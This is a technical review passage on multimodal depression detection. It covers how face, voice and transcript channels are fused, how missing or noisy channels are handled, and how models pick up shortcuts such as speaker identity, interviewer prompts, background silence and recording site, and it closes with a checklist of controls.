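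## Combining face, voice and words when one channel is poor

A laptop in a dark bedroom may record a patient's voice clearly but produce a picture too dark to use. On a busy ward, the face may be easy to measure while other voices drown out the patient's. A system that uses several channels could rely on the better one, but whether it does depends on how its developers combined the channels, a step called fusion.

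### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Early fusion joins the measurements from all channels into one row of numbers and trains a single model on it. Guan and Yin describe this as simple but sensitive to missing channels and to differences in scale. A model can also easily overlook a channel that supplies few numbers. For example, 17 action-unit intensities joined to an embedding of 1,024 numbers make up less than 2% of the row. If the camera fails, developers still have to fill the empty places, often with zeros. But an intensity of zero means that a muscle did not move, so a covered camera produces the same numbers as a motionless face.

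In intermediate fusion, each channel has its own network, and the networks exchange information, often through cross-attention, before the system makes a prediction. For each moment of speech, cross-attention calculates how relevant each moment of video is and mixes in the most relevant video information. This can capture a smile that does not fit a flat voice, but it also lets noise in one channel affect the other. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) tested image-and-text models with the image withheld, and a cross-attention model had one of the largest drops in performance. The paper links such drops partly to the missing information and partly to the dependence between channels that a model learns in training.

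In late fusion, a separate model for each channel produces a probability, and a rule combines the probabilities. Developers can drop a channel without retraining the other models, but combining only the probabilities loses relationships in time between channels, such as a smile during a sad sentence.

### Weighting a channel by its quality

Late fusion can give each channel a weight q for the quality of its recording:

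p = (q_face · p_face + q_voice · p_voice) / (q_face + q_voice).

Suppose the face model gives a probability of depression of 0.35, and the voice model, working on a noisy recording, gives 0.85. With equal weights, the combined probability is (0.35 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.60. Reducing the voice weight to 0.2 while keeping the face weight at 1 lowers it to (0.35 + 0.2 × 0.85) / 1.2 = 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes the classification from depressed to not depressed, as would any voice weight below about 0.43. A voice weight of 0 leaves the face model's 0.35.

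The weights should be based on measured errors. If the two models' errors are independent and neither model is biased, the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. If the voice model's weight is 0.2 times the face model's, its error variance is five times as large and its typical error about 2.2 times as large. Developers can estimate the voice model's error variance by running it on labelled recordings at several noise levels. If noise pushes the predictions in one direction, as background talk did in the study by Dumpala and colleagues, a lower weight reduces the bias but does not remove it.

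Signal quality can also depend on the symptom being measured. Suppose a system lowers the voice's weight linearly from 1 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB to 0 at 0 dB. If someone speaks 3 dB more softly in the same noise, the weight drops by 0.15, so the system relies less on the voice even though soft speech is itself a sign of depression.

A given probability must also mean the same thing in each channel. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, trained three single-channel models with thresholds of 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50, so an output of 0.6 meant "not depressed" from one model and "depressed" from the other two. A threshold tuned for all three channels may also be wrong when one is missing.

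### Averaging in the AVEC 2019 baselines

Ringeval and colleagues used late fusion without quality weights, averaging the severity estimates of all their audio and visual models. The table gives their results on E-DAIC.

| Model | CCC, development | RMSE, development | CCC, test | RMSE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice: counts of typical sound patterns | 0.272 | 6.43 | 0.045 | 8.19 |
| Voice: spectrum processed by an image network | 0.305 | 8.00 | 0.108 | 9.33 |
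| Face: action units | 0.115 | 7.02 | 0.019 | 10.0 |
| Face: image network | 0.269 | 7.72 | 0.120 | 8.01 |
| Average of all models | 0.336 | 5.03 | 0.111 | 6.37 |

As mentioned earlier, averaging lowered the RMSE on the test set but also lowered concordance. Simple algebra shows how both can happen. Let D be the bottom half of the CCC formula, the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the true scores plus the squared difference between their means. Then

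RMSE² = D · (1 − CCC).

D is 8.01² / 0.880, or about 72.9, for the best face model and 6.37² / 0.889, or about 45.6, for the average of all models. The covariance between predictions and true scores is CCC × D / 2, so it fell from 4.4 to 2.5. Averaging reduced D by about 37% and the covariance by about 42%. Because CCC depends on the ratio of the two, it hardly changed, while the RMSE fell along with D.

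Both models were tested on the same 56 participants with the same true scores, so D can only have fallen because the predictions varied less or had a smaller average offset. Averaging several models usually reduces the spread of the predictions, because their errors partly cancel. D also caps the variance of the true scores at 45.6, so their standard deviation is at most 6.8. Predicting the group's average score for everyone would therefore have given an RMSE of at most 6.8, close to the fused system's 6.37 and possibly better.

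### What face and voice add to words

Those baselines left out the words, which in an interview may include direct reports of symptoms. Kang and colleagues compared words and voice on 180 DAIC-WOZ interviews and added a timing channel. The 24 timing measurements describe turn-taking, such as how long each side talks and how long the participant takes to answer. They tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the best macro F1 on the 33 development participants. The chosen weights were 0.0 for voice, 0.3 for words and 0.7 for timing.

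| Channels | Development, tuned weights | Test, tuned weights | Test, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.673 | 0.545 | |
| Words | 0.690 | 0.631 | |
| Timing | 0.746 | 0.631 | |
| Voice and words | 0.700 | 0.568 | 0.525 |
| Voice and timing | 0.775 | 0.612 | 0.537 |
| Words and timing | 0.804 | 0.669 | 0.650 |
| All three | 0.804 | 0.669 | 0.545 |

On the test set, every combination that gave any weight to the sound of the voice did worse than words alone. The researchers represented that sound with WavLM, a speech network they did not retrain for depression, and the result rests on 33 people, 12 of them depressed. This result does not show that speech is uninformative, because response delays and pauses are vocal cues too, and timing received most of the weight. However, a hidden person controlled the interviewer, and the choice of questions may have affected the timing.

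With 45 test participants, the gain from fusion is also uncertain. Adding timing to words corrected 10 decisions but introduced 8 errors. Adding words to timing corrected two decisions and introduced no errors.

Other studies found larger benefits from voice or face. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities*, trained one system, SCD-MLLM, on five datasets and tested it with different channels. Besides datasets described earlier, they used EATD, which has audio recordings but no video of 162 Chinese student volunteers, and CMDC, which has clinical interviews with 78 Chinese participants. The table gives F1 scores.

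| Dataset | Words | Words and voice | Words and face | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2014 | 0.475 | 0.681 | 0.554 | 0.694 |
| EATD | 0.643 | 0.749 | | |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.643 | 0.697 | 0.594 | 0.614 |
| D-Vlog | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| CMDC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Adding the voice improved F1 on every dataset where the words left room for improvement. Adding the face helped on two datasets but hurt on DAIC-WOZ, and the researchers attribute the drop to questions unrelated to depression, such as where the participant grew up. The large gain on AVEC 2014 may partly reflect poor transcripts, which left more for the other channels to add. The researchers transcribed the German speech automatically and machine-translated it into English.

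Differences of a few points in this table may not be meaningful. A second table in the paper appears to describe the same system under the same conditions, but gives 0.608 instead of 0.643 for words on EATD and 0.916 instead of 0.937 for words and voice on D-Vlog. The language model's answers were partly random, which may explain the discrepancy.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment*, tested their system on social media videos. It was 83.3% accurate with face and voice, 80.3% without the voice and 78.6% without the face, so each channel added something to the other. The test did not include words, so it cannot show what either channel adds to them.

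*Multimodal Depression Detection Through Conversational Interactions with an Emotion-Aware Social Robot* (2026) reports that words contributed most to its system on E-DAIC, while losing face or voice caused moderate declines. The researchers replaced one channel at a time with random noise during both training and testing. Because the model could learn to ignore the noisy channel, the experiment measures how much each channel adds but doesn't test what happens when a working channel suddenly fails. The researchers also installed the system in a small robot that talked with 22 adults. Its mean absolute error was 4.7 PHQ-8 points, up from 3.4 on DAIC-WOZ, but the participants, setting and equipment all differed, so the cause of the increase is unclear.

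To measure what a channel adds, researchers need to test every combination on the same people. Face, voice and words have seven combinations: each alone, three pairs and all three together. Developers should tune each combination equally carefully, and report how many wrong decisions each added channel corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong. Guan and Yin ask researchers to compare any system that uses the face with voice alone, words alone, and voice and words together.

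Testing whether adding the face improves decisions also requires many people. Suppose adding the face changes one decision in ten, and two thirds of those changes are corrections. Detecting this improvement with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 70 changed decisions, and so about 700 people, whereas the DAIC-WOZ test set has 47.

### Language models that process sound and video

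Recent systems build on large language models that accept sound or images as well as text. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) based the system in *It Hears, It Sees too* on Qwen2-Audio, a speech-processing model with seven billion parameters. One network converts every 40 milliseconds of sound into a row of numbers, and another does the same for the facial measurements from the same 40 milliseconds. The system adds the two rows together before they reach the language model. This keeps face and voice aligned in time, but an error in face tracking also distorts the numbers for the voice.

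On the 35 development participants of DAIC-WOZ, F1 was 0.564 with words alone, 0.720 with words and voice, 0.643 with words and face, and 0.789 with all three. The researchers then scored 200 excerpts of each interview at each of three lengths (30, 75 and 120 seconds) and took a majority vote, which raised F1 to 0.844. On the 47 test participants, the full system reached an F1 of 0.825, compared with 0.79 for the best earlier system in their comparison.

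The 0.564 from a text model of similar size may understate the contribution of the words, since a larger text model reached 0.636 on the same people. Zhao and colleagues also point out that removing the sound may disrupt a system designed around it, which would exaggerate the value of the voice. The gain from the face reflects a change in only a few people's results. If a system detects 9 of the 12 depressed participants and raises 4 false alarms, F1 for the depressed group is 0.72, and avoiding two of the false alarms raises it to 0.78.

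*DepressionAgent* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model, Qwen3-Omni, without training it on depression labels. The model takes on a series of separate roles, three of which describe the words, the voice and the face. It then assesses the words, and separately the voice and face together, each time arguing that the person is at risk, looking for innocent explanations and reaching a verdict. If the two verdicts conflict, the system reconsiders the evidence. If the result is "low risk", it rereads the transcript before deciding.

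DepressionAgent reached an F1 of 95.7% on the D-Vlog test set and 83.0% on the LMVD test set, both drawn from collections of vlogs. The best earlier system in each comparison reached about 78%. The researchers also tested different channels on all the D-Vlog videos they could obtain. The last row of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the result for a program that gives everyone the same answer.

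| Input | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| Voice | 57.1% | 39.8% |
| Face | 44.7% | 0% |
| Face and voice | 63.8% | 54.8% |
| All three | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Always answering "depressed" | 55.3% | 71.2% |

With the face alone, the system identified no depressed people. One likely reason is that it received only 64 images per video. D-Vlog videos last about ten minutes on average, so the images would be more than nine seconds apart and miss most smiles.

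Zhu and colleagues credit face and voice with raising accuracy from 89.6% with words alone to 92.4% with all three channels. But accuracy with all three channels was also 89.6% before the system read the transcript a second time. If the words-only version did not include this second reading, the improvement could have come from the words.

The words predict the labels well partly because D-Vlog's annotators judged what each speaker talked about. To test this, the researchers deleted every transcript sentence that contained an explicit depression term. Accuracy fell to 86.9% and sensitivity fell from 93.7% to 82.7%. However, the audio still contained the deleted sentences, and Qwen3-Omni can process speech, so they may still have influenced the result.

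Sensitivity also depended on the underlying language model. On the same videos and with the same roles, it was 69.5% with GPT-5.5 and 60.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A supplier that replaces the language model in such a product should therefore validate the whole system again.

Noise can also cause errors in these systems that acoustic measures would not detect. Clinicians who reviewed DepressionAgent's written reasoning found that it had sometimes treated lyrics in background music as the participant's own words.

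### Training for a missing or noisy channel

Modality dropout removes a whole channel from randomly chosen training examples so that the model learns to work without it. *AffectVerse* (2026) measured its effect on emotion recognition. Without dropout, performance was 5.12% lower when a channel was missing. Dropping channels with a probability of 0.30 cut this gap to 0.66%, but lowered performance with all channels present by 1.95%. A probability of 0.15 removed 63% of the gap and lowered performance with all channels present by 0.57%. A clinic with reliable equipment might prefer less dropout than one that assesses patients over poor connections.

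Noise injection adds random numbers to the features during training. Malika (2025), in *MLGA*, scaled each channel's features to a total length of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number. This disturbed the words much more than the face. The words had 768 numbers, so the noise had a typical length of 0.1 × √768, or 2.8, nearly three times that of the signal. The facial measurements had 16 numbers, so the noise had a typical length of only 0.4. To disturb the channels equally, developers would need to set the noise separately for each one. Even then, random numbers poorly imitate real disturbances such as a turned head or another person talking.

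Adaptive weighting lets a system change how much it relies on each channel from one recording to the next. SCD-MLLM, by Chen, Tan and colleagues, checks whether sound and video are present. If both are, it fuses them, and if one is missing, it passes the other directly to the language model. This check only detects absence, so it still counts a recording full of traffic noise as present. DepressionAgent instead reconsiders conflicting verdicts, which corrected 111 wrong decisions but made 59 correct ones wrong. Disagreement is an imperfect guide to quality because channels can disagree about an unusual patient even when both are good, and can agree when both are bad.

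### Why random masking is too easy

Many robustness tests remove channels at random. *Missing-by-Design* (2026), on detecting sentiment in videos, uses two common designs, removing either a fixed set of channels or a random share of them. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025), which did not involve faces or voices, replaced one channel with zeros in half of the cases. This lowered the AUC of a late-fusion system by 4.7 points and that of the paper's own system by 2.9. Late fusion protects against a missing channel only if the system also sets that channel's weight to zero.

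Masking long stretches is more realistic than removing scattered frames. Deleting half the video frames at random leaves most smiles visible in neighbouring frames, whereas a camera that freezes for five minutes misses every smile in that time. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) masked continuous stretches in every combination of channels. The mean absolute error was 0.648 with 80% of the words missing and 0.801 with all of them missing, but only 0.611 with all of the voice missing and 0.604 with all of the face missing.

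In practice, several channels often fail at once. If three channels each fail independently in 10% of interviews, two or more fail together in 2.8% of interviews. If a poor internet connection causes all the failures, all three fail together in 10%. Leaning back from a laptop makes the face smaller in the picture and the voice quieter in the recording. Noise can also corrupt the words, because most systems transcribe them from the same recording. A test that corrupts the voice but supplies a perfect transcript therefore overstates how well the words can make up for poor audio.

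Channel failures can also be related to depression. A person who looks down and speaks softly gives the system less to measure in both face and voice, and random masking cannot reproduce that link. Guan and Yin recommend testing realistic failures such as a poorly visible face, corrupted sound or a missing transcript. Researchers can do this by degrading the sound, the picture and then both in the original recording, and rerunning the whole system each time, including transcription.

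Accuracy alone can hide the effect of poor or missing data. *Senti-iFusion* (2025) describes a sentiment model that still appeared highly accurate with 90% of its data missing, even though it predicted "weakly negative" for most examples. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each kind of channel failure.

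## Checking that the score comes from the patient's behaviour

Even with clean recordings and every channel working, an accurate system may be measuring something other than depression. The depressed and non-depressed people in a dataset may, for example, have been asked different questions or recorded with different microphones. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the condition. Training favours any feature that predicts the labels, so a model can learn to rely on a shortcut as easily as on a real cue, such as smiles or pauses.

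### Speaker identity

Developers often cut each interview into many short segments to get more training examples. If they divide the segments at random, the same person's voice ends up in both the training set and the test set. All of a person's segments have the same label, so a model that recognises the voice can repeat the label it learned.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much accuracy is inflated when the same speakers appear in the training and test data. They cut the participants' speech from 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 people for testing. Half of those people's segments, 714 in all, formed the test set. They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first contained only speech from the other 151 people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused half of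 the test speakers' segments. The test set and the amount of training data stayed the same, so a large difference in accuracy has to come from the overlap.

They tried three designs. In each, they either left the speech network as its makers had trained it ("frozen") or trained it further on the depression labels ("fine-tuned"). The table gives the percentage of test segments classified correctly.

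| Model | Test speakers also in training | New speakers | New speakers, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 76.75 | 54.06 | 57.59 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 97.65 | 58.74 | 62.36 |
| XLS-R and 88 voice measures, frozen | 62.32 | 57.28 | 59.38 |
| XLS-R and 88 voice measures, fine-tuned | 66.99 | 58.68 | 54.76 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined, frozen | 76.26 | 64.47 | 55.90 |
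| wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined, fine-tuned | 98.31 | 70.31 | 66.57 |

The fine-tuned wav2vec model's accuracy fell from 97.65% to 58.74% when it was tested on speakers who were not in its training data. In the whole corpus, 133 of 189 people are not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would be right for 70.4% of them. The test set had a different balance, which Yeh and colleagues do not report but which can be calculated from one of their results. The fine-tuned XLS-R model with adversarial training had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077, both with and without overlap. A program that gives every segment the same answer, and is right for a share p of them, has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) for that answer, which is 0.7077 when p = 0.5476. The larger group therefore made up about 55% of the test segments. The fine-tuned wav2vec model beat a constant answer by only four percentage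 points, or 28 segments, about as many as one and a half people contributed.

Adversarial training is meant to remove speaker identity. A second classifier is trained to identify the speaker from the speech network's internal values, while the speech network is trained to make that classifier fail and still predict depression. This recovered 3.6 of the 39 points that the fine-tuned wav2vec model had lost. It raised accuracy on new speakers in three of the six versions and lowered it in the other three. Much of the identity information also remained. When the test speakers were in the training set, the fine-tuned wav2vec model could still identify the speaker for 67% of segments, down from 91%, compared with 2.6% by chance.

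The best model reached 70.31% on new speakers, which may reflect some real information about depression. But the test used a single split of only 38 people, and the researchers scored segments rather than people. Each participant gave only one interview, so when a person's segments appear in both the training and test data, they share a room, a microphone and a day as well as a voice. We cannot tell from this experiment which of these the models recognised.

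Yeh and colleagues treat the overlap as a model of repeat visits, where a system already has a patient's earlier recordings. The patient's condition may have changed by a real second visit. A system that recognised the voice would repeat the old label, missing a recovery or a relapse.

A model can easily rely on who is speaking instead of their symptoms, because ordinary voice measures differ far more between people than they do with symptoms. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Measures from the two halves of each interview agreed at 0.84 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect. No measure correlated with the PHQ-8 score more strongly than 0.044, and the data ruled out correlations of 0.16 or more. In a second dataset, responders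 to the World Trade Center attacks recorded daily video diaries and rated their trauma symptoms. Their voices barely changed on days when their symptoms were worse.

These results do not cover pauses, one of the better-supported cues. Few DAIC-WOZ participants had severe symptoms, which may also explain why word length showed no effect in that dataset, even though patients in Hong Kong articulated more slowly than controls.

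Emotion recognition has the same problem. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven published speech models with and without speakers shared between the training and test data. Accuracy was lower without shared speakers in all 21 comparisons, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. In a corpus with 107 speakers, one model's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 49.6%. Recognising a speaker usually reveals the label in a depression dataset, but it did not by itself do so in these corpora, because the actors recorded every emotion.

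The same people can also appear in datasets that researchers collected separately. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) examined this overlap in face recognition, at a setting that allows one false match in a million comparisons. A model missed 1.38% of true matches, but this rose to 19.14% after the researchers removed the test people who also appeared in its training dataset. Depression datasets carry a similar risk, because E-DAIC includes many of the people in DAIC-WOZ. A model trained on DAIC-WOZ and tested on a new random split of E-DAIC may be tested on people who were in its training data.

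It is often impossible to tell from a paper whether its developers avoided overlap. Danylenko and Unold (2026) reviewed studies that used DAIC-WOZ in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*. At least six of the 66 studies whose quality they assessed had the same people on both sides of the split, and another 16 described their methods too poorly to check, according to *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026).

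### Leaks that remain after a clean split

Even when the training and test sets contain different people, information about the test group can enter the work at another step. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* describes two ways this happens. If developers add altered or blended copies of recordings to enlarge the training set before dividing the participants, a copy of a test person's recording can end up in training. Developers may also use the test labels to set the decision threshold, decide when to stop training or choose among several models. The reported score is then still too high, even though no test recordings enter the training set.

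Normalisation, which rescales a speaker's measurements by that speaker's own average and spread, can also leak test data. Baah-Mensah and Owusu describe an emotion model that reached 84.3% when its developers used the test speakers' recordings for this step, and 75.7% when they did not. A clinic could use the first method only if it already had several recordings of each new patient.

Ishikawa and Duke tested how much the choice of model matters on E-DAIC. They trained 96 configurations and ranked them by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set, then again by their scores on the 56 people in it. The best configuration on the test set ranked 41st in cross-validation, and the two top-three lists had no entry in common. When the researchers resampled the test participants, that configuration came first only 32.3% of the time. If a team tried all 96 and published the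 best test score, that score would mostly reflect luck.

To avoid relying on one small test set, Ishikawa and Duke also trained a model 275 times, leaving out a different participant each time and predicting that person's label. The model combined the participants' words with a depression estimate that a large language model made from the whole conversation. Its macro F1 was 0.723, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 82%. Ishikawa and Duke know of no higher score under this protocol. Adding sound or facial measurements did not consistently improve the score.

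### The interviewer's questions

Ellie, the virtual interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, has a fixed list of 191 prompts. According to *Automatic depression severity assessment with deep learning using parameter-efficient tuning*, two clinicians in another room chose among them during the conversation. Through Ellie, they asked about any history of depression and, if a participant reported one, how recovery was going. A model can therefore infer the participant's answer from the follow-up question.

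In *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the dataset, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models only on the participants' words and others only on Ellie's. They tested the models on the 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. A graph-based model, which links words to the interviews they occur in, reached a macro F1 of 0.85 from the participants' words and 0.88 from Ellie's. Requiring both versions to agree before calling someone depressed raised the score to 0.90. These scores correspond to five, four and three mistakes, so the combined version classified two more people correctly than the version that used only the participants' words.

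The position of the words that the interviewer-only model used to identify depressed people is stronger evidence than these small differences. The words clustered in one part of the interview, usually after the halfway point, where Ellie asked about past mental health problems. A second model, a Longformer (a language model for long documents), scored 0.84 on Ellie's lines from the second half alone, the same as on her lines from the full interview, but only 0.60 on those from the first half.

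*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to E-DAIC and the Italian corpus Androids, and used the official test sets of the two English datasets. The table gives macro F1.

| Data | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Androids, five-fold average | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Androids, five-fold average | Graph | 0.93 | 0.97 |
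| DAIC-WOZ, development | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Graph | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Graph | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development | Graph | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The effect is clearest in Androids, where the models relied on questions about family, work and the past week, even though the interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

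In the English data, the advantage of using the interviewer's words is smaller and less consistent. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer did much better with the participants' words than with those of Ellie, the interviewer. Its development score from Ellie's lines was 0.73, whereas Burdisso and colleagues had reported 0.84 for the same kind of model on the same interviews two years earlier. The researchers also chose each model's settings by its development score, which helps to explain why the graph model's score fell from 0.88 in development to 0.62 on the test set. Models can use the interviewer's words as a shortcut, but the 0.90 score probably overstates how well this works on new interviews.

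The shortcut can help predict depression because a past diagnosis makes current depression more likely, but a clinician who has asked about past diagnoses already knows the answer. A system that depends on Ellie's follow-ups would also lose this information when another interviewer asks different questions.

Deleting the interviewer's words does not remove their influence, because the questions also determine what the participant talks about. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to find symptom-rich passages and passages with few symptoms in each E-DAIC interview. Their text model's probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher for the symptom-rich passages than for the others from the same person. The audio model's probability hardly changed (−0.004). Talking about poor sleep or low mood is valid evidence, but a text model could score the same patient much lower after a conversation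 about holidays. The audio result may mean that the voice does not depend on topic, or that the audio model had learned little.

The timing of a conversation can carry the same information. Kang and colleagues excluded Ellie's words from their system because of the known shortcut, but nine of their 24 timing measurements describe Ellie's turns alone, and several others combine her turns with the participant's. They recommend repeating the test with only the participant's timing.

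A high score on these datasets therefore needs to be compared with the score of a model given only the interviewer's lines. Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, report a macro F1 of 0.90 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.71 on E-DAIC. They mention the problem with interviewer prompts, but describe their sessions as containing both speakers' utterances. They also added interviews written by a language model. In one passage they say they added these to the training data, but in another they describe the test set as also mixing real and generated sessions. Until someone tests the system on real interviews with the interviewer's lines removed, the 0.90 is weak evidence that it detects depression from the patient's behaviour.

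### Silence and the first second

Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the people who questioned him. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports a similar failure. Models trained on a widely used set of recordings with the speech removed still identified people with Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy, so the background sound must have differed between patients and controls.

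In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other collections, including E-DAIC. They trained the same type of classifier separately on the full recordings, on only the first second of each, and on the stretches a speech detector marked as free of speech. In 84% of the E-DAIC recordings, the first second contained no speech, and in most of the rest it contained the experimenter's voice. They trained and tested on different people, and repeated every test after applying noise-reduction software. The table gives weighted F1 on E-DAIC.

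| Features | First second | Full recording | Silence | First second, denoised | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 voice measures | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 88 voice measures | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With wav2vec features, the full interview was no more useful than its silences or its first second. Jouaiti and Ma conclude that recording conditions may be influencing such results. But always answering "not depressed" scores about 0.66, and eight of the 18 scores are no higher. The wav2vec result is 0.08 higher, a gap of four or five people in a test set of about 55, which could easily be chance. On E-DAIC, the experiment is better evidence that these models learned very little from the voice than that they found a shortcut.

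In the original sound, each of the three feature sets scored the same, to two decimals, on the first second as on the full recording. A model trained on the first second and tested on full recordings also scored 0.75, the same as the 88 measures did in both of the other conditions. These matches would occur if the software had mistakenly analysed the same short excerpt each time. They may be a coincidence, but someone should repeat the experiment before relying on its results.

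Silence is also an imperfect control, because the speech detector used a strict threshold. Soft speech, breaths and sighs could remain in the "silence" and carry real cues.

Other collections give clearer evidence that recordings contain cues to where they were made. UCLASS contains speech from people who stutter, some recorded in a clinic and others at University College London. A classifier using wav2vec features identified the place with a weighted F1 of 0.89 from the silences alone, compared with 0.85 from full recordings. In TORGO, a set of recordings of people with and without a speech disorder, Jouaiti and Ma traced the predictions mainly to loudness. After they set all the recordings to the same overall loudness, a model trained on silence still reached 0.92.

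### Sex and recording site

A speaker's sex is easier to detect from their voice than their mood is. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) counted the labels in the DAIC-WOZ training set and found that 17 of 44 women were depressed, compared with 14 of 63 men. On this training set, a program that flagged every woman and no man would correctly flag 17 of the 31 depressed people and clear 49 of the other 76, giving a sensitivity of 55%, a specificity of 64% and a macro F1 of 0.58. The voice model of Kang and colleagues reached a macro F1 of 0.545 on the DAIC-WOZ test set. The training and test sets contain different people, but the two scores show why a voice model should be compared with a rule based on sex.

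Depression is also more common among women in the general population, so it is reasonable to include sex in a risk estimate. But a clinic can record sex without analysing the patient's voice, so it is more useful to measure how much voice and face data add to a model that already includes age and sex.

A model can use the recording site as a shortcut when the share of depressed people differs between sites. Suppose researchers record 100 people at a clinic, 60 of them depressed, and 100 at a university, 20 of them depressed. A model that recognised the room and flagged everyone at the clinic would have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 67% without using anything the participants did. If both sites had the same share of depressed people, recognising the room would not help. Features that reveal the site are therefore a warning sign, especially when site and label are correlated.

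### A checklist of controls

A developer can run all of these tests on existing data, and a buyer can ask for the results.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Separate people | Divide participants before augmenting, normalising, selecting features, tuning thresholds or choosing a model. Check for people shared with any earlier training data. | A participant, or a copy of their recording, appears on both sides. |
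| Shuffled labels | Exchange labels at random between people, so that all of a person's segments get the same new label, then repeat the whole procedure several times. | The average score stays above chance. |
| Patient-only speech | Remove the interviewer's words, voice and timing. Listen to a sample of the result. | The score drops sharply, or the interviewer remains audible. |
| Interviewer only | Train the same model on the interviewer's side alone. | It does about as well as the patient-only model. |
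| Silence only | Train on stretches without speech and on the first second. For video, use the background with the person removed. | It beats a constant answer or matches the full recording. |
| Demographics only | Train a simple model on age, sex and other facts known before the interview. | The full system adds little to it. |
| Site prediction | Use the same features to predict the place, device or month of recording. | Prediction succeeds, and the share of depressed people differs between sites. |

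Isolating the patient's speech takes care. E-DAIC includes only the participants' transcripts, so *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) used software to identify who was speaking and then had to filter out the software's mistakes. DAIC-WOZ lists the time of each utterance, but Kang and colleagues left out ten interviews with known faults. In some of these, the transcript was out of sync with the audio, so cutting by the listed times could have kept Ellie's voice and discarded the participant's.

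Developers should run every control on the same people and with the same type of model as the full system, and report AUC or balanced accuracy next to the score of a model that always gives the same answer. A small test set can also hide a shortcut. The official E-DAIC test set has 17 people labelled depressed and 39 labelled not depressed. A model with no information would get an AUC between about 0.33 and 0.67 in 95% of tests of that size. A silence-only model that scored 0.62 might be using a real shortcut, but this test could not distinguish its score from chance.

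Controls detect only the shortcuts that someone thought to test. A video model might rely on a headset that only one group wore, and the background test would miss this if removing the person from the video also removed the headset. Researchers also cannot control for participants' medication, smoking or income if the dataset does not include this information.

A system that passes the controls may still base its score on behaviour that has another cause, such as Parkinson's disease or fatigue. Ruling that out requires recordings of people who have those conditions but are not depressed. The controls also cannot correct errors in the labels or show that the system works for people unlike those in the dataset.

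## Testing on new people, languages and clinics

A system that passes every control on one dataset can still fail on another. A clinic's patients may speak a different language from the people in the training data, have other illnesses, and answer different questions into a different microphone. Most published accuracy figures come from studies in which none of these conditions differed between training and testing.

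### Average accuracy across studies

*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) combined 105 studies of speech. Most of them compared several models or sets of voice features, so the researchers averaged the best results from each study separately from the worst.

| Measure | Average of best results | Average of worst results |
|---|---|---|
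| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The gap of roughly 20 points mainly reflects developers' choices of algorithm and features. A team that fixed its design in advance would, on average, score somewhere between the two columns. The upper column probably also includes some luck, since highlighting the best of many designs favors lucky results, as Ishikawa and Duke showed with their 96 configurations. Neither column estimates accuracy on a new dataset.

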